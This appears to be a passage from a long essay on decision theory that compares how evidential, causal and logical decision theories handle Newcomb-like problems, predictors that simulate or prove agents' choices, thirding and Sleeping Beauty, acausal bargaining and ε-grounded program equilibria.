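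Neal supports this with a variant of the smoking lesion case. Defenders of EDT often say that a smoker would notice her craving before she decided. She would then already know that she probably has the lesion, so smoking would be no further evidence of it and she may as well smoke. In Neal's variant, everyone has the same craving, and the lesion instead affects which decision rule people follow. Her decision is then her first evidence about whether she has the lesion. He thinks she should still smoke, although EDT appears to imply that she shouldn't.

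John Pollock supposed that the Predictor relies on a gene and that the agent can take a test for it. The result would tell her roughly what is in the opaque box, and almost everyone would agree that she should then take both boxes. Since she would do this whatever the result, Pollock concludes that she should also do it without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that these are different problems because her choice is a sign of what the box contains only before she takes the test. In his view, assuming that this makes no difference amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong.

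Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it commits him to avoiding information. Suppose *R* is 0.8 and the agent thinks the two variants of the gene are equally likely. Under EDT, taking one box without the test has an expected value of $800,000. If she takes the test, she will take both boxes and can expect $501,000. So under EDT she should refuse even a free test, although it cannot change what is in the box. If the Predictor uses only categories, the case for taking both boxes seems stronger to me than the case for taking one.

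### Omicron

A predictor can also work out which choice an agent's way of deciding will produce. Soares illustrates this with a predictor called Omicron. Omicron cannot tell what picture someone is about to draw, because that might depend on her mood, her memories and the wind on her face. But it can easily predict whether she will take one box. Soares thinks that a person can reduce a simple problem like this to a comparison of payoffs, which involves only a small part of her mind that he calls her decision algorithm.

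Omicron and the agent are like the two calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, except that the agent is a much longer calculation and her decision algorithm is only one part of it. Omicron has already found what that part returns. According to Soares, reasoning accurately about the algorithm's result creates an instance of the algorithm in the sense that matters for the decision. In that sense, her algorithm was present when Omicron filled the boxes, even though she was not. An LDT agent may therefore treat the contents of the box as depending on what her algorithm returns, though Soares would not say that she controls the past.

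Whether Omicron simulates the agent depends on how it predicts her choice. It might run her decision algorithm step by step, which would be a simulation, though not of a whole person. It might instead prove what the algorithm returns, much as one can prove without running a CDT program that it will print "both". If such a proof counts as an instance of the algorithm, then "instance" only means something whose answer cannot differ from the algorithm's, which is a much weaker relation than simulation.

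The difference affects what the agent should do. Aaronson and Neal argue that CDT recommends taking one box because the agent may herself be the simulation. But a few lines of proof have no thoughts or point of view, so if Omicron uses a proof, she knows that she is the original, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Omicron is therefore a rival to Aaronson's "you-complete" Predictor as an account of how prediction works, but it supports one-boxing only for someone who already accepts LDT, or who accepts EDT and relies on the correlation alone.

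Omicron could be nearly perfect at predicting people who have a settled view of Newcomb's problem, and much worse with people who are meeting it for the first time. Soares grants that when someone is still torn between decision theories, much more about her affects the choice, so her algorithm is harder to separate from the rest of her. Neal makes a similar point about participants whose choice might depend on whether they recall an old memory.

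### Right by luck and right for a reason

Soares also argues that an imperfect Predictor makes no difference of principle. One can divide any such problem into the case where the forecast is right and the case where it is wrong. All the theories agree on how to combine cases, he says, so anyone who rejects LDT must reject what it recommends when the forecast is right. In that case, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. (He has sketched a proof of this but not checked it carefully.)

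A CDT agent can reply that the argument divides the cases as Nozick's second table does, into those where the forecast is right and those where it is wrong. When she imagines choosing differently, she keeps the contents of the box fixed, so a right forecast becomes a wrong one. The argument also proves more than Soares wants. One could divide the smoking lesion problem into the case where smokers have the lesion and abstainers do not, and the reverse case. In the first case it is better to abstain, yet LDT recommends smoking. To use the division, one needs a reason to think that the forecast would still have been right if the agent had chosen differently. Omicron's reasoning about her algorithm provides such a reason, but a correlation with height does not.

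LDT still lacks a general method for supposing that the agent's algorithm returns something other than what it actually returns. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents are possible, so the supposition would not be contradictory. On this proposal, the Predictor would only have to respond to what kind of agent she is, and nobody would need to decide whether a proof contains an instance of her algorithm.

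### When the agent can predict the Predictor

In the cases so far, the agent could not find out what the forecast was. In "agent simulates predictor", a problem that the researcher Gary Drescher described, she has far more computing power than the Predictor and can work out exactly what it did. This ability can leave her worse off. If she calculates the forecast before she chooses, then whatever she finds, she gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. A Predictor that knows she reasons like this can tell that she will take both, even though it cannot run through her calculations. It leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. Someone who could not calculate the forecast, and whom the Predictor expected to take one box, would get $1,000,000.

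*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the Predictor both search for proofs. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the act in the first such proof it finds. The versions use two standard axiom systems, Peano arithmetic (PA), which concerns whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

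In one version, the agent searches ZFC for proofs up to a fixed length, while the Predictor searches PA with no limit. The Predictor thus has more computing power, and the agent has stronger axioms. The agent takes one box in the following way:

1. ZFC proves that if PA proves the agent takes one box, then it does, because ZFC can prove that PA is sound.
2. ZFC also proves the converse. The agent's search must end, so if it takes one box, PA can prove this by writing out every step of the search.
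3. The agent can therefore prove that if it takes one box, the Predictor will find a proof of this and fill the opaque box, so that taking one box yields $1,000,000.
4. It cannot prove that any act yields $1,001,000, provided that ZFC is consistent. It takes one box, and the box is full.

The other version swaps the two methods: the agent searches for proofs in PA without limit, and the Predictor makes a bounded search in ZFC. The agent can now work through the Predictor's whole search and find its result. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. The Predictor can prove all this within its bounded search, so it leaves the box empty.

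A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that the agent's axioms in this second version cannot prove the Predictor's axioms consistent. One could therefore argue that the agent has no reason to trust the forecast and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing, but not that it yields a million. Either way, the forecast is correct, and the Predictor made it without running the agent, whose search was too long for it to run. A program can therefore sometimes predict another program perfectly without simulating it.

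*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar reversal between two players. Each names a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they named; otherwise neither receives anything. One player can predict the other perfectly, and the other knows it. The player who cannot predict names 9, and the predictor's best response is to name 1, as if the other player had moved first.

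### Whether to work out the forecast

The extra computing power is not harmful in itself in either game. The agent can avoid the harm by not calculating the forecast, or by calculating it and ignoring it. Either works only if the Predictor can tell in advance that she will not act on the result, so secretly resolving to ignore it would gain her nothing.

She still benefits from a model of the Predictor. She should know its dependence function, the rule for how its forecast varies with her policy. The agent in the successful version has exactly this knowledge, and it proves that the opaque box will be full if it takes one box, without first finding out whether the box is full. If she calculates the forecast itself and treats it as settled, her reasoning no longer accounts for the dependence. Something similar happens to a participant who learns her category and the Predictor's rule for it,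 because her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box.

An agent who calculates the forecast is in much the same position as one facing two transparent boxes. Neal notes that supporters of both EDT and CDT generally recommend taking both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the visible $1,000 and take only the other box, because a Predictor that foresees this policy fills that box. The transparent version can also break down, since no forecast can be right about an agent who takes only that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. An LDT agent could apply the one-box policy to a forecast she had calculated. But the proof-based agent in the failed version treats everything it proves as fixed, and there is no accepted general rule for which proven facts an agent should disregard when choosing a policy.

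### The link each theory requires

EDT counts any correlation that remains given what else the agent knows, including some that seem irrelevant. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If it takes the best option, it is probably damaged and needs an expensive reset, so EDT may recommend the poor one.

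On this account of CDT, the agent uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. She removes the arrows leading into her act, sets the act to the option she is considering, and follows the remaining arrows forward. She therefore ignores any correlation, however strong, that comes from a common cause of her act and the forecast. The forecast matters to her decision only if an arrow leads from her act to the box, as it would if she were the Predictor's simulation.

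LDT also allows for logical constraints. Soares and Fallenstein think these arise whenever others know how an agent makes decisions and act on what they expect it to do. The knowledge can be imperfect: their example is an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. The theories then recommend the following in Newcomb's problem:

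| What the forecast rests on | EDT | LDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about her category, with *R* above 0.5005 | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Accurate reasoning about her decision procedure | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| A simulation she cannot tell from herself | One box | One box | One box, if she cares about the original's winnings |
| Accurate reasoning about her decision procedure, when she already knows the forecast | Both boxes | One box, on Yudkowsky and Soares's version | Both boxes |

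The first LDT entry assumes that the people in the Predictor's data used a different decision procedure from hers. If they used the same one, their choices and hers would be outputs of the same function, and LDT might recommend taking one box.

An agent may not know which method the Predictor uses. Suppose she gives probability *m* to its having reasoned correctly about her procedure, and otherwise thinks that the contents of the box do not depend on what she decides. LDT recommends one box when

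*m* × 999,000 > (1 − *m*) × 1,000,

that is, when *m* is above 0.001. With the usual sums of money, an LDT agent should therefore take both boxes only if she is almost certain that the Predictor did not reason about her procedure at all.

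## When a prediction can be treated as if it were a simulation

A CDT agent takes both boxes if the Predictor has merely proved what she will do, because she can be sure she is not its simulation. But perhaps she should treat even such a proof as if it were a simulation of her. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether one can redescribe any Newcomb-like problem as one involving simulations, so that CDT permits the policy that is best in advance. No later version or published reply seems to have appeared since November 2024.

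A policy here assigns a probability to each act, such as 0.9 to taking one box. The best policy in advance is the one whose holders can expect the highest payoff, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box for certain. This standard is evidential, so it can differ from CDT's. If the Predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, committing to one box as an adult would not affect the forecast, and she would have no reason under CDT to commit. Cooper and colleagues still count one-boxing as best, because agents with that policy tend to find the million. They want to know whether CDT can lead to the same policy when the agent is unsure who she is.

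### A Predictor that sometimes guesses

The self-location argument, which puts the advantage of one-boxing at $499,500, concerns a Predictor that always simulates the agent. Suppose that the Predictor is right only 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues model it as tossing a fair coin. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. After heads, it guesses, and fills the box with probability 1/2. The two policies are then worth

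one box: 1/2 × 1,000,000 + 1/2 × 500,000 = $750,000

both boxes: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 500,000 + 1,000 = $251,000

so one-boxing is best in advance. CDT's recommendation depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that she is the simulation. After heads, only the original faces the boxes. After tails, both the original and a simulation do. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made well known in 2000.

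Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

Halfers answer 1/2. The philosopher David Lewis argued that Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes. Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3. They argue that she could be experiencing any of three wakings, only one of which follows heads, and that she should consider all three equally likely.

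Halfers and thirders still disagree. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers. Beauty could reach 1/3 by ordinary updating on being awake only if she thought she had an even chance of waking after heads, but the experiment guarantees that she wakes. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends the thirders with the example of a visitor, Prince Probability, who enters the laboratory and finds Beauty awake. If he is equally likely to come on either day, he had an even chance of finding her awake after heads and was certain to after tails, so he should now give heads a probability of 1/3. A halfer can deny that Beauty learns what he learns, because he could have found her asleep and she could not have found herself asleep.

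*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) compares the two answers by how Beauty would bet. If she follows the strategy that does best in the long run, a series of bets can guarantee her a loss if she is a halfer, but not if she is a thirder. This favours thirding as a guide to action, although a halfer may say that Beauty needs a different betting rule rather than a different belief.

For the 75% Predictor, halfers give 1/2 to the coin's having landed heads and split the other half evenly, which leaves a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation. Thirders give 1/3 to each of the three positions. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is the original, so its expected advantage under CDT is

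halfers: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250

thirders: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = $332,667

Halfers and thirders should both take one box, and they disagree only when the Predictor is barely better than chance. If the Predictor simulates the agent with probability *t* and otherwise guesses, its accuracy *R* is (1 + *t*)/2. Thirders take one box when *t* is above 0.001, which means *R* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as EDT's. Halfers take one box when *R* is above about 0.501.

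Thirding and EDT agree exactly because of how many instances of the agent face the boxes. She can expect 1.5 on average, with one after heads and two after tails. Multiplying the thirder's advantage by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is the difference between the two policies' expected payoffs in advance. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved more generally in 1997 that CDT with thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance, provided that other parties' choices depend on the agent's only because they are exact copies of her. Cooper and colleagues therefore build on a general form of thirding, in which the agent's credence in being at some point in the story is proportional to how many times she can expect to be there.

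Here, CDT "permits" a policy if no act would do better at the moment of choice, given that the agent expects every other instance of herself to follow that policy. More than one policy can pass this test.

### A twin and three simulations

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and makes her decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea decides once, and her payoffs are as follows:

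| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Because the twins reason alike, Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with some probability *F*(*p*). This is the dependence function. In the first version,

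*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora is less decisive than her sister. Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect and 5/6 when Dorothea is certain to cooperate.

Now imagine that on each waking Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea and looks at what most of them do. She follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two of the three cooperate with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so Theodora cooperates with probability

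1/6 + (5/6 − 1/6) × (3*p*² − 2*p*³) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³,

which is *F*(*p*) again. Dorothea can therefore act as though this were how Theodora decides.

In the redescribed problem there are six simulations of Dorothea and one original, so a thirder in her position has a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. If she is one, her choice affects the majority only when the other two simulations on that waking split, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating by 2/3. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on her other waking, which has probability *F*(*p*). The CDT advantage of cooperating is

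(6/7) × 3 × (2/3) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *F*(*p*) − (1/7) × 2.

It is zero at *p* ≈ 0.36 and *p* ≈ 0.88, and negative at *p* = 0. CDT therefore permits three policies: defecting with certainty, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88.

Her expected payoff in advance is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)². The three policies are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, and they include both the best and the worst of all possible policies. Seven times the CDT advantage is exactly the slope of the payoff curve. An agent using CDT with thirding therefore judges small changes in *p* by that slope, and she finds nothing to improve at a peak or a trough of the curve, where the slope is zero, or at an end of the range from which every small step lowers the payoff. The agent in Neal's example with three unreliable simulations can get stuck on taking both boxes for the same reason. Choosing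 the best of the policies CDT permits requires something other than CDT.

### Which forecasts have an exact model

With a fixed number of simulations, each pattern of results has a probability made up of *p*s and (1 − *p*)s multiplied together. The other party responds to each pattern with some probability, which cannot be negative. Any dependence function that arises in this way is therefore a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, so these are exactly the functions with an exact simulation model. Theodora's function qualifies because one can rewrite it as

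(1/6)(1 − *p*)³ + (1/2)*p*(1 − *p*)² + (5/2)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (5/6)*p*³.

When there are only two acts, a polynomial has an exact model as long as it does not reach 0 or 1 while *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. (A function that is always 0 or always 1 also qualifies.) The function 4*p*(1 − *p*), which fails this test, describes someone who always cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin and never cooperates if she is certain what to do. However many times this person simulated a coin-tossing agent, the simulated agent might defect every time by chance. The results would then look just like those for an agent who always defects, and this person would have to defect, so cooperation with the coin-tossing agent could never be certain.

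In the second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she now cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She thinks that Theodora is as likely to cooperate on both wakings as she is to cooperate once, so the probability for a single waking is

*F*(*p*) = √(0.8*p* + 0.1).

Dorothea's expected payoff is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, and her best policy is to always cooperate. But no fixed number of simulations can give the square root function exactly, because it is not a polynomial.

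More simulations give a better approximation. If Theodora runs four simulations and three cooperate, she puts the observed share of 0.75 into the formula and cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As the number of simulations grows, the share approaches *p* and her behaviour approaches *F*(*p*). Cooper and colleagues show that such approximations exist for every continuous dependence function (one without jumps), and that the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one. With enough simulations, cooperating with certainty is Dorothea's only permissible policy under CDT.

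The approximation has to be chosen sensibly, because CDT's recommendations depend on the slope of the payoff curve, and an approximation can stay very close to the curve while wiggling up and down around it. Each wiggle adds a flat point, where CDT gives no reason to change the policy. Cooper and colleagues show that with badly chosen approximations, CDT can permit any policy at all.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

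If only the slope matters, the simulations need to reproduce only how the dependence function responds to small changes around the policy that the agent expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a local model exists exactly when the function is differentiable, that is, when it has a definite slope at every point.

Suppose that the medicated Dorothea is certain she will cooperate. One simulation per waking is then enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. These figures give the right slope at *p* = 1, but they are wrong for a larger change. If Dorothea always defected, Theodora would cooperate with probability √0.1, or 0.316, not 0.527. Cooper and colleagues reply that CDT compares single acts, so the results of a wholly different policy are irrelevant to it. However, the imagined simulations now depend on the policy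 Dorothea expects to follow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Theodora is actually running them.

Their last method dispenses with simulations. They call it Generalised Generalised Thirding, because it extends the general form of thirding to parties who are not copies of the agent. Suppose that the agent shifts a small fraction *ε* of her probability towards some act *a*. For each other party, the method requires a weight *ρ* and a response *τ*(*a*), which is itself a policy, such that

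*F*(new policy) = *F*(old policy) + *ε* × *ρ* × (*τ*(*a*) − *F*(old policy)),

apart from an error that shrinks faster than *ε*. The weight measures how strongly the other party's behaviour follows a small change in the agent's, and the response is what it moves towards. The agent then does two things:

1. She divides her credence over the points at which someone acts, in proportion to the expected number of times each occurs multiplied by the weight of the party acting there.
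2. In working out the effect of choosing *a* at one of these points, she supposes that the party there carries out *τ*(*a*).

For an exact copy, the weight can be 1 and the response can be *a* itself, which is ordinary thirding. In the medicated case, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea's own decision a weight of 0.8, because the medicine leaves her choice intact 80% of the time, and give Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself and gains her 0.6 if she is Theodora, so its advantage is

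(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

CDT therefore permits cooperation. The general theorem is that, for any differentiable dependence function, CDT with these credences permits exactly the policies that no small shift towards any act would improve, and these always include the best policy.

### The poisoned wine

All of these methods can fail when the dependence function has a jump. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent receives a bottle of wine, which the Predictor poisoned the day before if it foresaw any chance, however small, that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the only sensible policy is never to drink.

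CDT does not permit this policy. Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If she is somehow part of the prediction, her choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is good, because the Predictor foresaw no chance of her drinking it, so she would gain 1 by drinking. Drinking therefore looks better if she has any credence that she is the real agent. The same is true under any theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions. First, the theory gives her some credence that she is an exact copy of herself whenever such a copy exists, with her choice making the copy's matching act more likely. Second, it gives no credence to situations that cannot arise under her policy. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no such theory can make CDT permit the best policy in every problem. Some problems with jumps may still be harmless.

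The difficulty comes from the jump at zero, because no number of simulations can detect every small chance of drinking. If the agent would drink with probability 0.0001, there is about a 90% chance that all of a thousand simulations would abstain. Suppose the Predictor instead runs one simulation and poisons the wine only if the simulation drinks. The expected payoff of drinking with probability *p* is then *p*(1 − 101*p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/202, where it is about 0.0025. CDT with thirding permits drinking with that probability.

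The theorems also require each instance of the agent to randomise independently. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. The Predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If she and the simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns her $0.50 on average. If they always do the same thing, any box she takes is empty, so she should decline. But if she expects both to decline and thinks she may be the original, each box has an even chance of containing $3, so CDT recommends paying for one.

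### A redescription without a simulator

The theorems start from a dependence function and construct simulations that would produce it. Many other mechanisms can produce the same function, so the theorems don't show that anyone is running a simulation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning program on a Newcomb problem in which the forecast is "one box" with probability *p*(2*R* − 1) + (1 − *R*). Simulating the program with probability 2*R* − 1 and guessing otherwise would give the same function, but the Predictor reads *p* directly from the program's policy.

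Even if the agent knew that there were simulations, the function would not tell her how many. The 75% Predictor could simulate her every time and do the opposite of what it found in one case out of four. The dependence function would be the same, but a thirder's credence in being the simulation would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can always add a simulation whose result nobody uses. The medicated Dorothea has an equally wide choice:

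| Redescription of the medicated case | Credence that she is herself | CDT advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, one simulation per waking | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding, weights 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| Approximation, 100 simulations per waking | 1/201 | about 0.004 |

All three support cooperation, so she does the same thing whichever one she uses. But they give different probabilities that she is Dorothea, so they cannot all be right, and the problem gives no reason to prefer one of them. The weights also don't reliably indicate how many simulations a model would need. Cooper and colleagues construct a function for which a weight of 2 is enough, but no local model of it exists with an average of two simulations. The credences look more like numbers chosen to give the right slope than like beliefs about who she is.

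Cooper and colleagues do suggest a reason to take them as beliefs. If an agent should decide what to identify with only by how it behaves or functions, then perhaps she should treat anything certain to match her act as a copy of herself, even an idea in the Predictor's mind. They also want the agent to be able to give credence to being someone whose observations differ from hers. Otherwise, twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma could tell themselves apart by the colour of their shoes, and CDT would again recommend defection. But a twin who sees that her shoes are red has excellent evidence that she is not the twin in blue shoes.

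If matching behaviour is enough to make something a copy of the agent, the idea also applies far too widely. The formal set-up allows any part of the world to depend on the agent's policy, provided that her policy is evidence about it. In the smoking lesion case, if smoking is still evidence of the lesion given everything else the smoker knows, the lesion can be described as a party that "chooses" cancer more often when she chooses to smoke. Generalised Generalised Thirding then gives her some credence that she is the lesion, and if cancer is bad enough, CDT implies that she should not smoke. Few defenders of CDT would accept this. They could require a copy to share the agent's way of thinking as well as her behaviour, but that would also exclude a Predictor that uses categories or a short proof.

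A CDT agent therefore needs some evidence about how the Predictor works before she can use the redescription as a reason to take one box. If she knows that the Predictor sorted people by height and schooling, she knows that she is not its simulation, even though a model with simulations would fit its record perfectly. If she knows nothing about its method, she can give some credence to being its simulation, and with the usual sums of money a very small credence is enough to justify taking one box.

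## The view that each party to a bargain must simulate the other

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows the Predictor's rule and record. The Predictor has no stated payoffs, so she need not ask whether it would gain by keeping the million. A distant bargaining partner has announced no rule and has never dealt with anyone she knows. It also has its own interests, and does best if it takes her favour and gives nothing back. According to one account of acausal bargaining, each party can rely on the other only by simulating it.

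### What the agent has to find out

Consider again the exchange of favours in which keeping the surplus gains an agent 1 and spending it on the other's goal gains the other 10. Let *g* be the probability that the partner gives if the agent gives, and *k* the probability that it gives if she keeps. Giving is then worth 10*g* to her and keeping is worth 1 + 10*k*, so she should give when

*g* − *k* > 0.1.

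(A CDT agent sets *g* equal to *k*, unless she thinks she may be the partner's simulation of her.)

The description of Newcomb's problem includes the corresponding probabilities. A Predictor that is right 99% of the time fills the box for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. In a bargain, the agent has to work them out from the partner's conditional policy, meaning what it would do for each choice she might make. Knowing that the partner is generous isn't enough, because if it gives with probability 0.95 whatever she does, the difference between the two probabilities is zero and she should keep her surplus.

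*g* can exceed *k* only if the partner's choice varies with hers, so the partner needs some model of her, unless the two are so alike that they tend to choose alike anyway. She also needs some reason to think that its choice varies in this way, and a model of the partner could supply one. This is a good argument for two-way modelling, but the mutual-simulation account goes further and requires both models to be simulations. The best reason to require simulations is that the partner has a motive to cheat. A rough model might capture the partner's general liking for cooperation but miss the late step at which it realises that it could keep the surplus after all. A simulation would include that step because it continues until the partner acts.

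### Negotiating inside a simulation

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a version of this account in a speculative 2018 essay, which *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) examines. In the essay, two players of a Prisoner's Dilemma sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. If they only look up each other's plans, they both defect, because one finds that the other means to defect and decides to do the same, and the other finds this out.

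The players do better if they use the simulations to negotiate. One player thinks of an offer, and the other discovers it by simulating her. She simulates him to check whether he accepts and then cooperates, and he checks her the same way. Neither has to trust the other, because each has seen the other keep the deal in simulation. In Alexander's larger story, the players are artificial intelligences that each control a universe. They hold the same negotiation in parallel, and if every simulation is perfect, they always reach the same result.

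The LessWrong description of acausal trade requires less than mutual simulation. It does not specify how the parties predict each other, and they need not be similar or want the same things. But both must be capable of prediction. If one defects because it is not clever enough to see the point of the trade, and the other foresees this, neither cooperates.

### Heinen's criticism

Heinen argues that acausal trade of Alexander's kind is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. A perfect simulation of a universe would be exactly like a real one, so Heinen counts it as a real universe. Because Alexander assumes that real universes cannot communicate, the host could learn nothing from its own simulation and so could not trade.

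This argument fails because two things can be exactly alike without being in the same place. The ban on communication applies to universes that have no causal connection. A simulation runs on the host's own computer, so the host can inspect it however closely it resembles something far away. Similarly, someone with an exact copy of a sealed letter can read the copy without opening the original.

Heinen's more serious argument is that any small error in a simulation would grow until the simulation no longer matched the original, and the host could not detect this without observing the original. A simple intelligence would also lag when simulating a more complex one. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could agree on one only through acausal trade, which already requires the limit.

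However, the agent only needs to know whether the partner would honour the deal, so the whole simulated universe doesn't have to stay in step. She can tolerate many mistakes even about whether the partner would honour it. With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 0.4, the difference is 0.2, twice what she needs. A lag is harmless if neither party has to act by a particular time. The parties also don't need to agree on a limit on complexity, since a complex agent that wants to trade can adopt a policy simple enough for others to predict.

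Errors matter more if the agent has to discover who her partner is by simulating the history of its universe. A small early mistake could change which intelligence ends up in control and what it values. She would then have a range of possible partners and need to weigh the deal by how likely each one is. That makes trade less attractive, but Heinen doesn't show that it makes trade impossible.

Heinen also remarks that events in the simulation would influence the host and change its original path. The harder problem is that the host acts on what it finds in its simulation, so anyone who simulates the host must also simulate it running that simulation.

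### A simulates B simulating A

Suppose that A decides by running every step of B's decision process and then copying the result, and that B does the same with A. A has to go through all of B's steps and at least one more of its own, so A's process is longer than B's. By the same reasoning, B's is longer than A's. Both can't be true of processes that finish, so neither ever reaches a decision. Alexander's two players face this regress, because a perfect simulation of either player's room includes a computer with a perfect simulation of the other's. (Andrew Critch, who prefers proofs to simulations, raises the same difficulty in *osgt is weird*.)

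Game theorists can study the regress exactly in a program game, where each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to work by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

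These early papers all contain the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. The program only compares two pieces of text, so cooperation between programs does not strictly require simulation. But one extra space in either program is enough to make both defect, as Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. Partners who have never been in contact would be very unlikely to write the same text by chance.

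A more natural program would run its opponent and copy its choice. This works if only one player uses the program, because the other does best to cooperate when it knows its choice will be copied. If both players use it, the two programs call each other forever.

### The ε-grounded program

Oesterheld found a simple repair, which he published in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program does the following:

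1. With a small probability *ε*, it cooperates without running the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the input, and copies the result.

Suppose both players submit this program with *ε* = 0.05. A's program will probably call B's, which will probably call A's again, but each call has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 calls, counting the first, and only about 0.6% of chains have more than 100. The last call cooperates and each earlier call copies the one after it, so both players cooperate every time.

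The program avoids the contradiction about lengths because A's program runs B's program afresh with different random numbers, and this new run may be shorter than the one in the real game.

A player might still hope to gain by submitting something else. Let *p* be the probability that the rival program cooperates. It gets the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so *p* is the same in both. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*p*, and with the payoffs above, the rival's expected payoff is

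1 + 4*ε* + (3 − 5*ε*)*p* − (1 − *ε*)*p*².

At *p* = 1 this is 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The curve is concave, and its slope at *p* = 1 is 1 − 3*ε*. If *ε* is below 1/3, that slope is positive, so the curve rises all the way to *p* = 1 and any lower *p* gives a smaller payoff.

| Probability that the rival cooperates | Rival's payoff, *ε* = 0.05 | Rival's payoff, *ε* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
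| 0 | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.34 | 2.95 |
| 0.83 | 2.83 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When *ε* is 0.4, a program that always defects does worse than one that always cooperates, but a program that defects about one time in six does slightly better than either. The limit on *ε* depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and *ε* can be as high as 2/3.

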